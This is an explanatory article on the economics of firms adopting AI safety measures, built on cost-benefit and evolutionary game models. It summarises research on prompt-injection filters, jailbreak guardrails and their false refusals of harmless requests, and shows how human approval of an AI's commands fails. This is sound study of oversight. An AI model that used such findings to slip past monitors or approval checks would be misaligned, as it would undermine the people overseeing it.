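# How firms that deploy AI decide whether to adopt safety measures

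## What a deployer decides when it adopts a safety measure

A company that uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system can usually make it safer by giving up money, speed, or some of the system's usefulness. A bank can have an employee check an AI's loan recommendation before acting on it, and a shop can filter what its chatbot writes to customers. A measure like this, which lowers the chance or size of harm from an AI system, is called a *mitigation*. Many mitigations are optional, so the safety of AI in everyday use depends partly on a great many separate decisions by the firms that use it.

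### Deployers and providers

The firm that decides whether to adopt a safety measure is often not the firm that built the AI. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of competing travel agencies that use chatbots for customer service. Training a leading large language model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so each agency pays an AI company for access to one. If a customer asks about cancelling a booking and the chatbot gives legal advice it is not qualified to give, the agency's reputation suffers.

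The travel agency is the *deployer*, a firm or public body that uses an AI system in its own products or operations, whoever built the system. The AI company is the *provider*, which builds the model and supplies it to deployers. To reduce the bad advice, the provider can train the model to be more careful, which helps every agency that buys it, and the agency can train it further on its own booking records, which helps only that agency. In Tsoy's model, the agencies bear the entire cost of accidents, on the reasoning that a provider does not fully control how its customers set up the chatbot.

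In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, a grieving customer had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him that he could apply after buying the ticket, but the airline's policy ruled out requests after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal disagreed, holding the airline responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

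Economic models mostly keep the roles of provider and deployer apart, as Tsoy does, but legal definitions separate them less neatly. The European Union's AI Act defines "provider" to include any firm that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name (European Commission, *Article 3*). An agency that commissions a chatbot and launches it under its own brand could therefore be both a provider and a deployer in EU law.

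### What the measures cost

A travel agency has roughly these options:

| Mitigation | What the agency would do | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Put awkward questions to the chatbot before launch and after each change | Staff time; an earlier launch |
| Filters | Run software that blocks suspicious questions or unsuitable replies | Computing costs; quick replies; some harmless conversations |
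| Monitoring | Log conversations and review the ones that look wrong | Reviewers' time and software fees |
| Human approval | Have an employee confirm each refund before the chatbot issues it | Wages; most of the speed |
| Access limits | Keep the chatbot out of the payment system | Set-up work; every task that needs the payment system |

Researchers have measured the drawbacks of filters more closely than those of testing or monitoring. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) compares several filters on a chatbot that teaches programming. The filters were meant to stop students from tricking the tutor into giving them complete solutions, and the test set contained 369 such attempts and 111 harmless questions. The strictest filter stopped every attack, but it took about a second and a half per query and blocked 18 of the harmless questions (16.22%).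 An agency would probably regret deploying a chatbot that blocked that many. Maiorano's own lighter filter took 2.5 milliseconds and blocked no harmless questions, but it let 46% of the attacks through. The test questions were synthetic, so the exact rates may not hold for real students, but the trade-off between stopping attacks and answering harmless questions quickly is clear.

The same trade-off appears with robots. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that an unguarded robot agent completed 61.87% of safe tasks, while guarded versions completed between 45.15% and 59.20%, mostly because the guardrails mistakenly blocked harmless instructions. Giving the worst performer a camera image as well as text raised its completion rate to 50.67%, but it also weakened the safety signal, so more attacks got through.

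Computing costs and mistaken refusals can fall quickly, however, at least for providers. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes filters that the AI company Anthropic runs on its own models, chiefly to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic reports that the first version added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%, while its successor adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries. The newer version saves computation by starting with a light check that reads the model's internal state as it writes and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more demanding filter. A travel agency that sends questions to a rented model cannot see that internal state, so it cannot build this kind of filter. A filter against weapons recipes also would not have caught the wrong advice about bereavement fares.

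Human approval may be among the weakest safety measures, though it looks like the most dependable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, note that it is impractical where decisions come too fast, as in a chat service with millions of users, and that people tend to trust an AI system more than it deserves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests from a coding assistant that asks permission before it runs a command. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

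Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had a reason to want human reviewers to do badly. The testers also knew that they were not working on their own projects, so they may have taken less care than usual. But even if real employees do twice as well, a firm that relies on human approval gets much less protection than it might expect.

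Access limits remove opportunities for the AI to do harm instead of trying to detect harm. One common form is *sandboxing*, which means running the AI in a closed environment where it cannot reach anything important. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs its own configuration. Access limits can also block useful work, since a chatbot that cannot damage bookings because it has no access to them also cannot change one for a customer.

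A clean test result proves little. Bengio and colleagues note that testers often miss faults, particularly when they have little access or money, and that tests before launch cannot anticipate every way a system will fail. So the agency pays for testing without knowing quite how far it can rely on the results. Monitoring at least gives the firm a record. In the model of *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), a deployer that monitors more is more likely to hold usable evidence when something goes wrong, and with evidence it can recover part of its losses. The recoverable share shrinks as switching to another supplier gets more expensive. If the firm could recover a share *δ* with no switching costs, it can recover *δ*/(1 + *s*) with a switching cost of *s*.

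### The decision rule

Tsoy writes the agency's profit as its sales minus four things: production costs, the cost of safety accidents, the fee for the model and the agency's own spending on safety. As a formula,

profit = sales − production costs − accident costs − model fee − safety spending.

Safety spending is an expense in this sum, but it also reduces accident costs and can help the firm avoid fines and keep customers. Together, these gains are the *private benefit*, the part of a mitigation's benefit that the paying firm receives itself. A firm that cares about profit adopts a mitigation if and only if the private benefit exceeds the cost.

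The *shared benefit* is the part of a safety measure's benefit that goes to anyone other than the deployer. Customers who would have acted on bad advice are better off, and so are other travel agencies if a scandal at one agency would have put people off chatbots in general.

Suppose that for each unit of deployment (say, a thousand customer conversations) a mitigation costs 10, brings the firm a private benefit of 4 and brings everyone else a shared benefit of 20. These are made-up numbers, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Then:

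- The firm's own gain from adopting is 4 − 10 = −6, so it declines.
- The gain to everyone, the firm included, is 4 + 20 − 10 = 14, so adoption is worth 14 more than it costs.

The result in this example is bad even though the firm has done its sums correctly and nobody is careless or badly informed. Bengio and colleagues describe the general problem as a market failure, in which private firms have less reason to prevent harm that falls on third parties, arrives late, or is hard to trace to its source.

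The Air Canada case illustrates how small the private benefit can be. A mitigation that costs C$10 per thousand conversations pays for itself only if it prevents at least one C$812 award in about every 81,000 conversations. A private benefit of C$4 per thousand conversations corresponds to preventing one such award in about 203,000. These figures leave out bad publicity and the airline's own time, which could easily matter more than the award. The customer first asked for his refund in November 2022 and got his ruling in February 2024. Most people would presumably have given up and borne the loss themselves, so the firm would not count it when deciding whether to adopt the mitigation.

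Adopting a safety measure is rarely an all-or-nothing decision. In Tsoy's model, each firm chooses how many examples to collect for safety training, and each additional example reduces accident costs by less than the one before. If accident costs are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, a firm must collect four times as many to halve them. The firm stops collecting when the next example would cost more than it saves. When the firm's private benefit is smaller than the shared benefit, it may therefore adopt a measure but do too little of it, which a yes-or-no count of adopters would miss.

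A firm can also decline to use the AI. According to *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), more capable systems reduce how much AI a firm can profitably deploy if its controls lag behind what the systems can do, because the security burden then grows faster than the productivity gain. In the running example, a firm that had to adopt the mitigation would lose 6 per unit, so a chatbot that had been earning less than 6 per unit would no longer be worth running.

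### What changes the sum

With these figures, a firm adopts the measure if its private benefit rises by more than 6, if the cost falls below 4, or if smaller changes in both make the benefit exceed the cost.

Competition can make a safety measure more expensive. If a filter delays the agency's chatbot by a second and a half while a rival's replies at once, the filter also costs the agency the revenue from any customers who leave. Bengio and colleagues describe this pressure mainly among AI developers, who risk losing market share when they delay a release for more testing. A deployer faces it at launch and, to a lesser degree, with every reply.

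Liability raises a firm's private benefit from adopting a safety measure by turning harm to customers into a cost for the firm. In the example, adoption pays only if the firm bears more than 30% of the harm counted in the shared benefit, since 4 + 0.3 × 20 = 10. If only one harmed customer in ten claims compensation and wins it, the private benefit rises from 4 to 6 and the firm still declines. Bengio and colleagues doubt whether existing liability law suits AI, because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and responsibility is spread over developers, application builders, deployers and users. Air Canada's case was unusually simple because it involved one company and one website, and there was a screenshot.

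Customers can supply the missing benefit if they can tell whether a mitigation is in place. A corporate client that books travel for its whole staff can write human approval of refunds into the contract, and losing that contract might cost the agency far more than 6 per unit. An individual traveller cannot tell whether a filter is running. An insurer raises the private benefit of monitoring if it charges less to firms that monitor well, and lowers it if it pays for accidents without checking how firms monitor.

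A small agency with no engineer has to hire one, which might raise a cost of 10 to 15. It may also have little idea how many accidents a filter would prevent. Bengio and colleagues report that evidence on how well safeguards work in real use is limited, including for small and medium-sized firms. So firms guess, and they can overestimate or underestimate what a measure will do. For example, an agency might pay for human approval because it sounds safe and get the 13.6%.

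Sometimes the provider makes a safety measure easier to adopt. In August 2026, Anthropic made its automatic check the default on several subscription plans of its coding assistant and stopped charging those users for the extra computation. Adopting the check then cost firms on those plans almost nothing, and they no longer had to decide to turn it on.

### Three meanings of adoption

"The firm has adopted human approval" can mean three things. *Adoption on paper* means that a written policy requires employees to approve the AI's actions. *Installed adoption* means that the software for requesting approval is in place. *Enforced adoption* means that, in practice, an action stops until somebody approves it.

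Anthropic's data show that a safety measure can be installed without being enforced. Every user of the coding assistant had a version of human approval installed, but 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the approval requests. At some point, 62% of users had used that mode or told the assistant to stop asking about shell commands, which can change or delete files. These figures describe individual users, many of them perhaps working alone, so they are not rates for firms. Even an enforced measure may fail, as it did when the testers approved the dangerous command.

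The decision rule can give a different answer for each meaning of "adopt". Suppose a safety measure offers a firm 4 units of private benefit, 3 of which come from clients who ask to see a written policy but check nothing else. Writing the policy costs 1, for a net gain of 2. Running the mitigation as well costs about 9 more and brings in the remaining 1. A profit-seeking firm would write the policy and stop there, and it could truthfully report in a survey that it has one.

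Much of the disagreement between studies of adoption arises because they measure different stages of it. If 80 of 100 firms have a safety policy, 50 have installed the software for it and 20 enforce the software's use, a researcher who asks managers about their policies will report 80%, one who inventories software will report 50%, and one who tries to get a forbidden action past the controls will report about 20%. All three figures are correct, and the differences between them don't show whether adoption is rising or falling. Studies also use different units, so a firm that runs its filter on half its conversations counts as an adopter in a study of firms, while a study of conversations counts only half of that firm's conversations as covered.

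## How adoption spreads or stalls in a population of firms

A travel agency's gain from filtering its chatbot may depend on how many other agencies already filter theirs. Swindlers blocked by one agency may try another, and corporate clients may come to expect whatever most agencies offer. Each firm's choice then changes what the others gain from filtering, so adoption across a market can grow, shrink or stop partway even though every firm applies the same decision rule.

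*Evolutionary game theory* is a way of working out which of these will happen. It tracks the share of a population that makes each choice, and that share changes with the choice's payoff. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, traces the method to a 1973 analysis of contests between animals. Economists now use it to study firms.

### From copying to an equation

Suppose a market contains a very large number of similar deployers, and each one either adopts a particular mitigation or does without it. Let *x* be the share that adopts. Let *D*(*x*) be the payoff advantage of adopting, which is an adopter's earnings minus a non-adopter's when the share of adopters is *x*.

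Firms change their minds by copying. Now and then a firm compares its earnings with those of another firm picked at random. If the other firm earns more, the first may copy its choice, and the larger the gap, the more likely it is to do so. The comparison can only change anything if one of the two firms is an adopter and the other is not, and the chance of that is proportional to *x*(1 − *x*). Multiplying by the size of the gap gives the speed at which *x* changes:

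d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)*D*(*x*).

This is the *replicator equation* for two choices. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) proves that copying of this kind leads to it. Under these *replicator dynamics*, a choice gains share whenever its payoff is above the average. The sign of *D* determines whether adoption rises or falls. Adoption stops changing when no firm adopts, when every firm does, or when *D* is zero and the two choices have the same payoff.

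Take the earlier made-up mitigation, with its cost of 10, private benefit of 4 and shared benefit of 20. Assume for now that all the shared benefit goes to other deployers, spread evenly, so that each firm receives 20*x* when a share *x* has adopted. Then:

- An adopter earns 4 − 10 + 20*x*.
- A non-adopter earns 20*x*.
- The difference, *D*, is −6 at every *x*.

The shared benefit has dropped out. It would drop out just the same if it were 200 instead of 20, because a firm receives it whatever it decides. (Strictly, an adopter gets back a sliver of the benefit it creates for the market, which is negligible among thousands of small firms but not among a few large ones.)

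*Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) applies the same logic to computer users deciding whether to buy protection against malicious software. A user buys it if ℓ*h* > *c*, where ℓ is the loss from an infection, *c* is the price of protection and *h* is how much protection lowers that user's own chance of infection. If other people's protection makes protected and unprotected users safer by the same amount, *h* stays the same and so does the user's decision.

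### Three illustrative markets

A shared benefit does affect the decision if adopters and non-adopters receive different amounts of it. The three markets below are illustrations, with numbers chosen so that every firm gets a payoff of 14 if all firms adopt and 0 if none do.

| Market | Adopter earns | Non-adopter earns | *D*(*x*) | Where adoption ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | 20*x* − 6 | 20*x* | −6 | 0% |
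| Tipping | 20*x* − 6 | 10*x* | 10*x* − 6 | 0% or 100%, depending on the start |
| Free-riding | 10*x* + 4 | 20*x* | 4 − 10*x* | 40% |

The equation doesn't specify how fast adoption changes, so suppose that a payoff gap of 1 shifts the ratio of adopters to non-adopters by 1% a month.

In the fading market, adoption that starts at 50% falls to 33% after a year, 19% after two years and 10% after three. The average firm's payoff falls from 7 to about 1.4 over the same period, even though each firm that drops the measure gains 6 by doing so, at any level of adoption. If less than 6 of the shared benefit reached other deployers and the rest went to customers, firms would be better off on average without the measure, and only customers would lose from its disappearance.

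In the tipping market, *D* is zero at *x* = 0.6. This is an *adoption threshold*, a share above which adoption grows by itself and below which it shrinks. If 65% of firms adopt, an adopter earns 0.5 more than a non-adopter, so other firms copy it, and the gap widens until every firm has adopted. At 55%, non-adopters earn more, and adoption shrinks until no firm adopts. Two markets with identical firms and costs can therefore end up at 14 and 0 because they started at different adoption shares. Adoption changes very slowly near the threshold. A market at 59% loses only about a third of a percentage point in the first year, so anyone who surveyed it twice would probably call it stable.

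The measure is a better buy in the free-riding market, where the first adopter gets a private benefit of 14. Early adopters come out 4 ahead. But non-adopters benefit more from other firms' protection than adopters do, and at 40% adoption both groups earn 8. If a campaign raised adoption to 60%, adopters would earn 10 and non-adopters 12, so the share would drift back toward 40%. Benefiting from other firms' mitigations without paying for one's own is called *free riding*. Firms in the fading market also free ride, until no shared benefit remains.

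A temporary subsidy could have a permanent effect in the tipping market if it raised adoption above 60%. In the other two markets, its effect would wear off.

### What makes the advantage rise or fall

Several things could make *D* rise with adoption among AI deployers. Suppose swindlers make 1,000 attempts a month to trick the chatbots of 100 travel agencies into giving refunds. If no agency has a filter, each faces 10 attempts. If 60 agencies install filters and the swindlers move on to the rest, the remaining 40 face 25 each. Once 90 have filters, the last 10 face 100 each. Going without a filter gets steadily more expensive, so the market may tip towards full adoption. However, most of those filters only move the attacks to other agencies, so adoption can spread this way without reducing total harm much. If the swindlers instead give up on travel agencies altogether, the unprotected agencies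 benefit as well and *D* falls.

Tools can get cheaper as more firms share them, because a company that sells filters can divide its development costs among more subscribers. It can also learn from the attacks on all of them. Wider adoption can also increase the benefit of a safety measure by changing what customers expect. When one agency in ten has human approval of refunds, a corporate client may treat it as a bonus, but when nine in ten have it, the client may refuse to deal with the tenth.

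Protection supplied by others lowers *D*. The clearest account of this, and of the opposite case, is about computer viruses and worms rather than AI. *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks* (Lelarge and Bolot, 2008) models a large network in which infected computers can infect their neighbours. In its worked example, a computer has ten neighbours on average, a 1% chance of catching the infection directly if it is unprotected, and a 50% chance of catching it from each infected neighbour.

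The incentive to protect a computer against infection falls as others adopt protection. Suppose that protection is perfect. If no other computer has it, an unprotected computer is almost certain to be infected, so protection is worth about 99% of the possible loss. If every other computer has it, only the 1% direct risk remains, and protection is worth 1% of the loss. When protection costs a tenth of the loss, free riding holds adoption to about 81% in the model, not far below the roughly 86% that would minimize the total cost to everyone.

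If protection stops direct infection but does nothing against infected neighbours, buying it is nearly pointless while most neighbours are unprotected, because the infection arrives through them anyway. It becomes worthwhile only when others have it too. There can then be two stable outcomes, one where everyone buys protection and one where nobody does.

Most real measures presumably fall between these extremes, and the results can too. In Lelarge's version, a protected computer still has a 10% chance of catching an infection from an infected neighbour, and the incentive to buy protection first rises with adoption and then falls. If protection costs 45% of the possible loss, Lelarge's equations imply that adoption collapses if it starts below about 51%, and otherwise settles at about 96%, where free riding stops it from rising further. Lelarge and Bolot also find that a better product can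 lead to less adoption at the same price, because people need each other's efforts when protection is mediocre, but some can stop buying it when it improves.

How much of this carries over to AI depends on whether harm spreads from firm to firm. *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (2022) points out that malware in one company can get into the connected computer systems of its business partners. An AI agent that reads messages from another firm's agent could perhaps pass on a malicious instruction in the same way. Wrong advice about bereavement fares can't spread like that, but the bad publicity can. If a scandal puts customers off every agency's chatbot equally, filtered or not, it gives neither kind an advantage, and the market is closer to the fading one.

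A population can get stuck at partial adoption. *The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) uses replicator dynamics to study doctors who are offered AI tools, such as software that writes up consultations. A doctor can reject the tool, use it only to save typing, or reorganise the whole clinic around it. Reorganising costs the most, and its large benefits appear only once enough colleagues have reorganised too. The model has two stable outcomes, one where every doctor reorganises and one where every doctor only saves typing. Rejection dies out because saving typing is worthwhile on its own.

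Ercole models the adoption of AI, not of safety measures, and has no data on how many doctors end up in each group. Still, the model's structure closely resembles the difference between having a safety policy on paper and enforcing it. In the earlier example, a firm that ran the mitigation as well as writing the policy was 8 worse off, so running it is worthwhile only if the firm also gains more than 8 in shared benefit that firms with only a paper policy do not get. If those firms get it too, the benefit cancels out, as before.

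Ercole's model also includes a cost that falls while adoption is above the threshold and never goes back up, because people forget the old way of working. A failed push for adoption can therefore make the next one easier. This is doubtful for safety measures whose main cost is wages for human reviewers, which firms pay every month.

### Why the Bass model cannot show a stall

Marketing researchers often describe the spread of a new product with the *Bass diffusion model*, which Frank Bass published in 1969. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) writes it as

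d*F*/d*t* = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*).

Here *F* is the share of eventual adopters that have already adopted, *p* is the rate at which firms adopt on their own initiative and *q* is the strength of imitation. With *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 0.4 per year, *F* reaches 25% after five years, 76% after ten and 96% after fifteen. Adoption follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as few firms are left to adopt.

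The right-hand side is positive until *F* reaches 1, so the curve always ends in full adoption. The equation has no term for firms dropping the product, or for the costs and payoffs that might lead them to. A modeller can get a plateau by declaring that only 40% of the market will ever adopt, but that builds the plateau in as an assumption. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, note that the Bass model reflects the introduction and growth of a product, and that other researchers have extended it to cover maturity and decline.

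With the same speed of copying as before, adoption in the free-riding market rises from 5% to about 22% in five years, much like the first five years of the Bass curve. After ten years it is at 35%, less than half the Bass figure, and it will never pass 40%. A forecaster with only the early data could easily expect full adoption.

These models may describe the spread of AI better than the spread of safety measures. Roman and Bertolotti cite a study that applied a similar model, borrowed from epidemiology, to over 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland to study how they adopted AI and other digital technologies. A firm that uses AI to work faster keeps much of the gain, so each success gives other firms a reason to follow, whereas much of the benefit of a safety filter may go to people outside the firm that pays for it.

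### Where the assumptions are weak

The replicator equation assumes a very large population, and Han notes that smaller ones call for methods that allow for chance. In a tipping market with 1,000 firms, 100 would have to change course together to get from 55% to 65%, while a couple of managers with strong opinions could tip a market with ten. Models also often assume that the population is *well-mixed*, meaning that any firm is equally likely to meet any other, as *Trust or Check?* (2026) does for the users and creators of AI systems. Real agencies probably compare themselves with others in their own city or trade association, so a measure could take hold in one such group while failing everywhere else.

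I think the assumption that firms are similar is more misleading, because differences between firms can produce the same adoption rate as free riding. Suppose that a measure costs 6 and lowers a firm's chance of an accident by 10 percentage points regardless of what other firms do, and that firms' losses from an accident are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The measure is then worth buying only for firms that would lose more than 60, so 40% adopt it. That is the same share as in the free-riding market, so an observer can't tell from the adoption rate alone whether firms are free riding.

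Firms can choose in many ways besides copying. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) surveys many of them, including the *best response* rule, under which firms switch to whatever pays best at the moment. For a yes-or-no choice, the rule matters less than one might expect, since any rule that favours the better-paying choice moves adoption in the direction of *D* and has the same threshold. One exception is that copying can't begin if no firm has adopted. In the free-riding market the first adopter would gain 4, but firms that only copy would never find this out. Firms that look ahead are a bigger exception. Lelarge's computer users choose according to how many others they *expect* to buy protection, and if everybody in a tipping market expects universal adoption, everybody adopts, even if nobody has adopted yet.

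The weakest assumption is that firms can tell which choice is more profitable. If agencies' profits vary by about 100 for reasons unrelated to safety, such as location, a payoff gap of 6 would be hard to distinguish from luck without comparing more than 2,000 firms of each kind.

Rare accidents make this worse. If a measure costs C$10,000 a year and prevents a C$200,000 accident that has a 10% chance of happening each year, adopting it saves a firm C$10,000 a year on average. But in any one year, nine in ten non-adopters earn more than the adopters do. Adoption still spreads if a firm's chance of copying another is proportional to the gap in their earnings, because the rare losses are so large, but it shrinks if firms simply copy whoever earned more last year.

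Lelarge doubts that firms know much about each other's security, because a firm that published its defences would also inform attackers. But a rival's safety policy may be on its website. A firm can therefore copy a successful competitor's policy without knowing whether anyone enforces it, so written policies may spread without being followed.

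## Evolutionary models of safe and unsafe AI

The three markets above used payoffs chosen to illustrate a point. A model of real competition needs a basis for its payoffs, and much of the work on AI starts with developers. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a race model that several later papers extend. Its players are teams that build AI, so applying it to a travel agency with a rented chatbot takes some work.

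### Two teams in a race

Two teams compete for a decisive lead in some area of AI. Getting there takes *W* rounds of development, and the winner collects a prize *B*. Each round also yields revenue *b* from products sold along the way, which the teams split in proportion to their speed. In every round, a team works in one of two ways:

- *Safe*: it pays a cost *c* for precautions and moves at speed 1.
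- *Unsafe*: it skips the precautions, saves *c* and moves *s* times as fast. A team that always does this has a probability *p_r* of a disaster that wipes out its earnings, and a team that does it half the time runs half that risk. In each round there is also a probability *p_fo* that someone finds out, and then the team earns nothing from that round.

Two equally fast teams share the prize. If only one is unsafe, it finishes in *W*/*s* rounds and takes the whole prize unless disaster strikes. Take the illustrative values that Han and colleagues use (*b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5, *B* = 10,000, *W* = 100, *p_fo* = 0.5) and a 60% risk of disaster. The average payoffs per round are then:

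| | Against a safe team | Against an unsafe team |
|---|---|---|
| A safe team earns | 51 | 1.8 |
| An unsafe team earns | 60.5 | 30.6 |

A team earns more by skipping safety precautions, whatever its rival does. But if both teams skip them, each earns 30.6, compared with 51 if both take them. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*.

Nearly all of this comes from the prize. Spread over 100 rounds, it is worth 100 a round, compared with 4 from products, and a safe team that faces an unsafe one has no chance of winning it. Han and colleagues also include a *conditionally safe* team, which starts out safe and then copies whatever its rival did in the previous round. That strategy protects cooperation in many repeated games, but it makes little difference here because the unsafe team gets ahead in the first round and stays ahead.

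### Imitation in a small population

The replicator equation leaves out chance, but Han and colleagues use a population of only 100 teams, where chance matters. As before, a team compares its average earnings, *f_A*, with another's, *f_B*. It now copies the other's choice with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*f_B* − *f_A*))).

This is the *Fermi rule*, and *β* is the strength of imitation. When *β* is 0.1, a team copies a rival that earns 10 more with a probability of 73%, and one that earns 10 less with a probability of 27%. When *β* is zero, the probability is 50% whatever the rival earns.

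Occasionally a team also tries something at random, which biologists would call a mutation. If mutations are rare, the population settles on a single choice before the next one arrives. The outcome then depends on how likely one mutant's choice is to spread to everybody, which is its *fixation probability*. For a choice A that appears in a population of *Z* players who all choose B, it is

1 / (1 + Σ Π e^(−*β*[*P_A*(*j*) − *P_B*(*j*)])),

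where *P_A*(*j*) and *P_B*(*j*) are the average earnings from the two choices when *j* players have chosen A. The product runs over *j* from 1 to *i*, and the sum over *i* from 1 to *Z* − 1. If A always earns more, the terms shrink quickly and fixation is likely. If the payoffs make no difference, every term is 1 and the probability is 1/*Z*.

With the payoffs in the table and *β* = 0.1, a lone unsafe team among 99 safe ones takes over the whole population about 64% of the time, while a lone safe team among 99 unsafe ones almost never does. In the long run, the population is therefore unsafe almost all the time.

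In a large population, the choice more likely to displace the other is the one that earns more when the population is split evenly between the two. This choice is called *risk-dominant*, and it is the one whose row in the table has the larger sum. The safe row adds up to 52.8 and the unsafe row to 91.1, so the unsafe choice is risk-dominant.

### The three regions

When the prize dwarfs everything else, the other terms can go, which leaves very simple payoffs. Measured in units of *B*/*W*, a safe team earns 1/2 against another safe team and 0 against an unsafe one. An unsafe team earns (1 − *p_r*)*s* against a safe team and half of that against an unsafe one. Two conditions follow:

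- The teams are better off all safe than all unsafe if 1/2 > (1 − *p_r*)*s*/2, which means *p_r* > 1 − 1/*s*.
- Safety is risk-dominant if 1/2 + 0 > (1 − *p_r*)(*s* + *s*/2), which means *p_r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the two bounds on the probability of disaster are about 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, disaster is so likely that imitation leads teams to be safe, which is also best for them. Below 0.33, speed is worth the risk to the teams, and imitation leads them to be unsafe. Between the bounds, imitation also leads them to be unsafe, but they would all do better if they were all safe. Han and colleagues call this region the dilemma zone and argue that regulation is useful only there. They think regulation in the low-risk region would hold back beneficial innovation.

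When *p_r* is above 0.78, safety prevails in the long run, but that could take longer than any industry lasts. The simplified payoffs imply an adoption threshold, as in the tipping market, whenever *p_r* is above 1 − 1/(2*s*), or 0.67 here. Safety spreads only once 82% of teams have adopted it if the risk is 0.7, or 18% if the risk is 0.9. A population that starts out entirely unsafe can cross that threshold only by chance. With the full payoffs and a risk of 0.9, a single safe team leads the population across it about once in 1,000 tries. Safety eventually prevails because the opposite change is even rarer.

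The argument for leaving the low-risk region unregulated also depends on whose welfare counts. Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the teams' average earnings, which leaves out customers. If a disaster costs outsiders as much as it costs the unsafe team, the risk above which universal safety is best falls from 0.33 to 0.17. A safety rule that seemed to hold back innovation at a risk of 0.25 then becomes worth having.

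Han and colleagues consider disasters that hurt both the unsafe team and its rival. This doesn't change the result when the prize for winning far outweighs the other payoffs, because a safe team racing an unsafe one already loses nearly everything it could.

More competitors make the dilemma worse, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, and a single unsafe team is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones. In a race among *N* teams, the upper bound becomes 1 − 1/(*N* × *H* × *s*), where *H* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. When *s* = 1.5, the upper bound rises from 0.78 for two teams to 0.94 for five, while the lower bound stays at 0.33.

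### Racing with no finish line

Han and colleagues also study a race so long that the prize barely matters from one round to the next. Teams then depend on product revenue, as most deployers do. Faster teams still win a larger share of each round's sales, but an unsafe team can no longer take everything.

With *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5 and no chance that unsafe behaviour is detected, teams earn more when all are safe than when all are unsafe if the risk of disaster is above 0.5. Always being safe is risk-dominant against always being unsafe only when the risk is above 0.64. For conditional safety the threshold is 0.25, because a conditional team loses only the first round to an unsafe rival and then matches it. Between 0.25 and 0.5, safety can therefore take over even though the teams would earn more if all were unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that policymakers should encourage risk-taking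 in such cases.

That conclusion depends partly on a questionable way of counting risk. In the model, a team's risk of disaster depends on how often it is unsafe, but the payoff table assigns a conditional team no risk for the many rounds in which it copies an unsafe rival. If the conditional team ran the same risk as its rival, its bound would be 0.5, exactly the point where safety starts to benefit the teams as a group, and there would no longer be a case for encouraging risk.

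Detection still has a large effect. If unsafe teams have a 50% chance of losing each round's revenue, always being safe is risk-dominant even when the risk of disaster is zero. A moderate, repeated chance of losing sales can therefore replace the risk of disaster as an incentive to be safe, and deployers can lose sales every week.

### Users who check

*Trust or Check?* adds users who can respond to what developers do, which the race model lacks. It models a population of users and a population of creators of AI systems, and a user deals with the same creator for *r* rounds. Creators choose between a safe system, which costs them *c* more, and an unsafe one, which exposes them to a penalty *v*. Users choose among five strategies, which differ in whether they use the system and how often they check it, at a cost of *ε* per check. The payoffs below are averages per round for the paper's main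 example, where *r* is 10, a safe system is worth 4 to its user and an unsafe one does harm worth 0.8.

| User's strategy | With a safe creator | With an unsafe creator |
|---|---|---|
| Always use, never check | 4 | −0.8 |
| Never use | 0 | 0 |
| Check every round, and use only if the creator was safe last time | 4 − *ε* | −0.08 − *ε* |
| The same, but check only a quarter of the time after three safe rounds | 4 − 0.475*ε* | −0.08 − *ε* |
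| The same, but check only a quarter of the time after three unsafe rounds | 4 − *ε* | −0.08 − 0.475*ε* |

Trust, in this model, means checking less often. It roughly halves the cost of dealing with a reliable creator.

When both populations follow replicator dynamics, the model has three simple long-run outcomes:

- Nobody uses AI and creators make it unsafe. This outcome is stable whenever unsafe AI harms its users.
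- Everybody uses unsafe AI. This is stable if unsafe AI is still better than nothing and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety (*v* < *c*).
- Everybody uses safe AI. This is stable if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety (*v* > *c*).

Safe and widely used AI therefore requires *v* > *c*. But a market that starts in the first outcome can stay there however large the penalty is, because a creator with no users gains nothing by paying for safety and no user wants to try an unsafe system.

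In the good outcome, users don't check creators at all. Their checks can help a market reach that outcome, or make up for a penalty that is too small. With a penalty of 0.1 and a safety cost of 0.5, a safe creator earns 3.5 a round from each user. An unsafe creator earns 3.9 from a user who never checks, but only 0.39 from one who checks and leaves. These payoffs imply that creators do better by being safe when more than about 11% of users check.

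Those 11% bear the cost of checking while everyone else benefits, so checking declines as users free ride. In the paper's simulations with this small penalty, creators stay safe when the cost of a check is low. When a check costs 0.5, users stop checking, creators become unsafe, users resume checking, and the cycle repeats. When it costs 1, a quarter of what a safe system is worth to the user, creators end up making unsafe AI that nobody uses.

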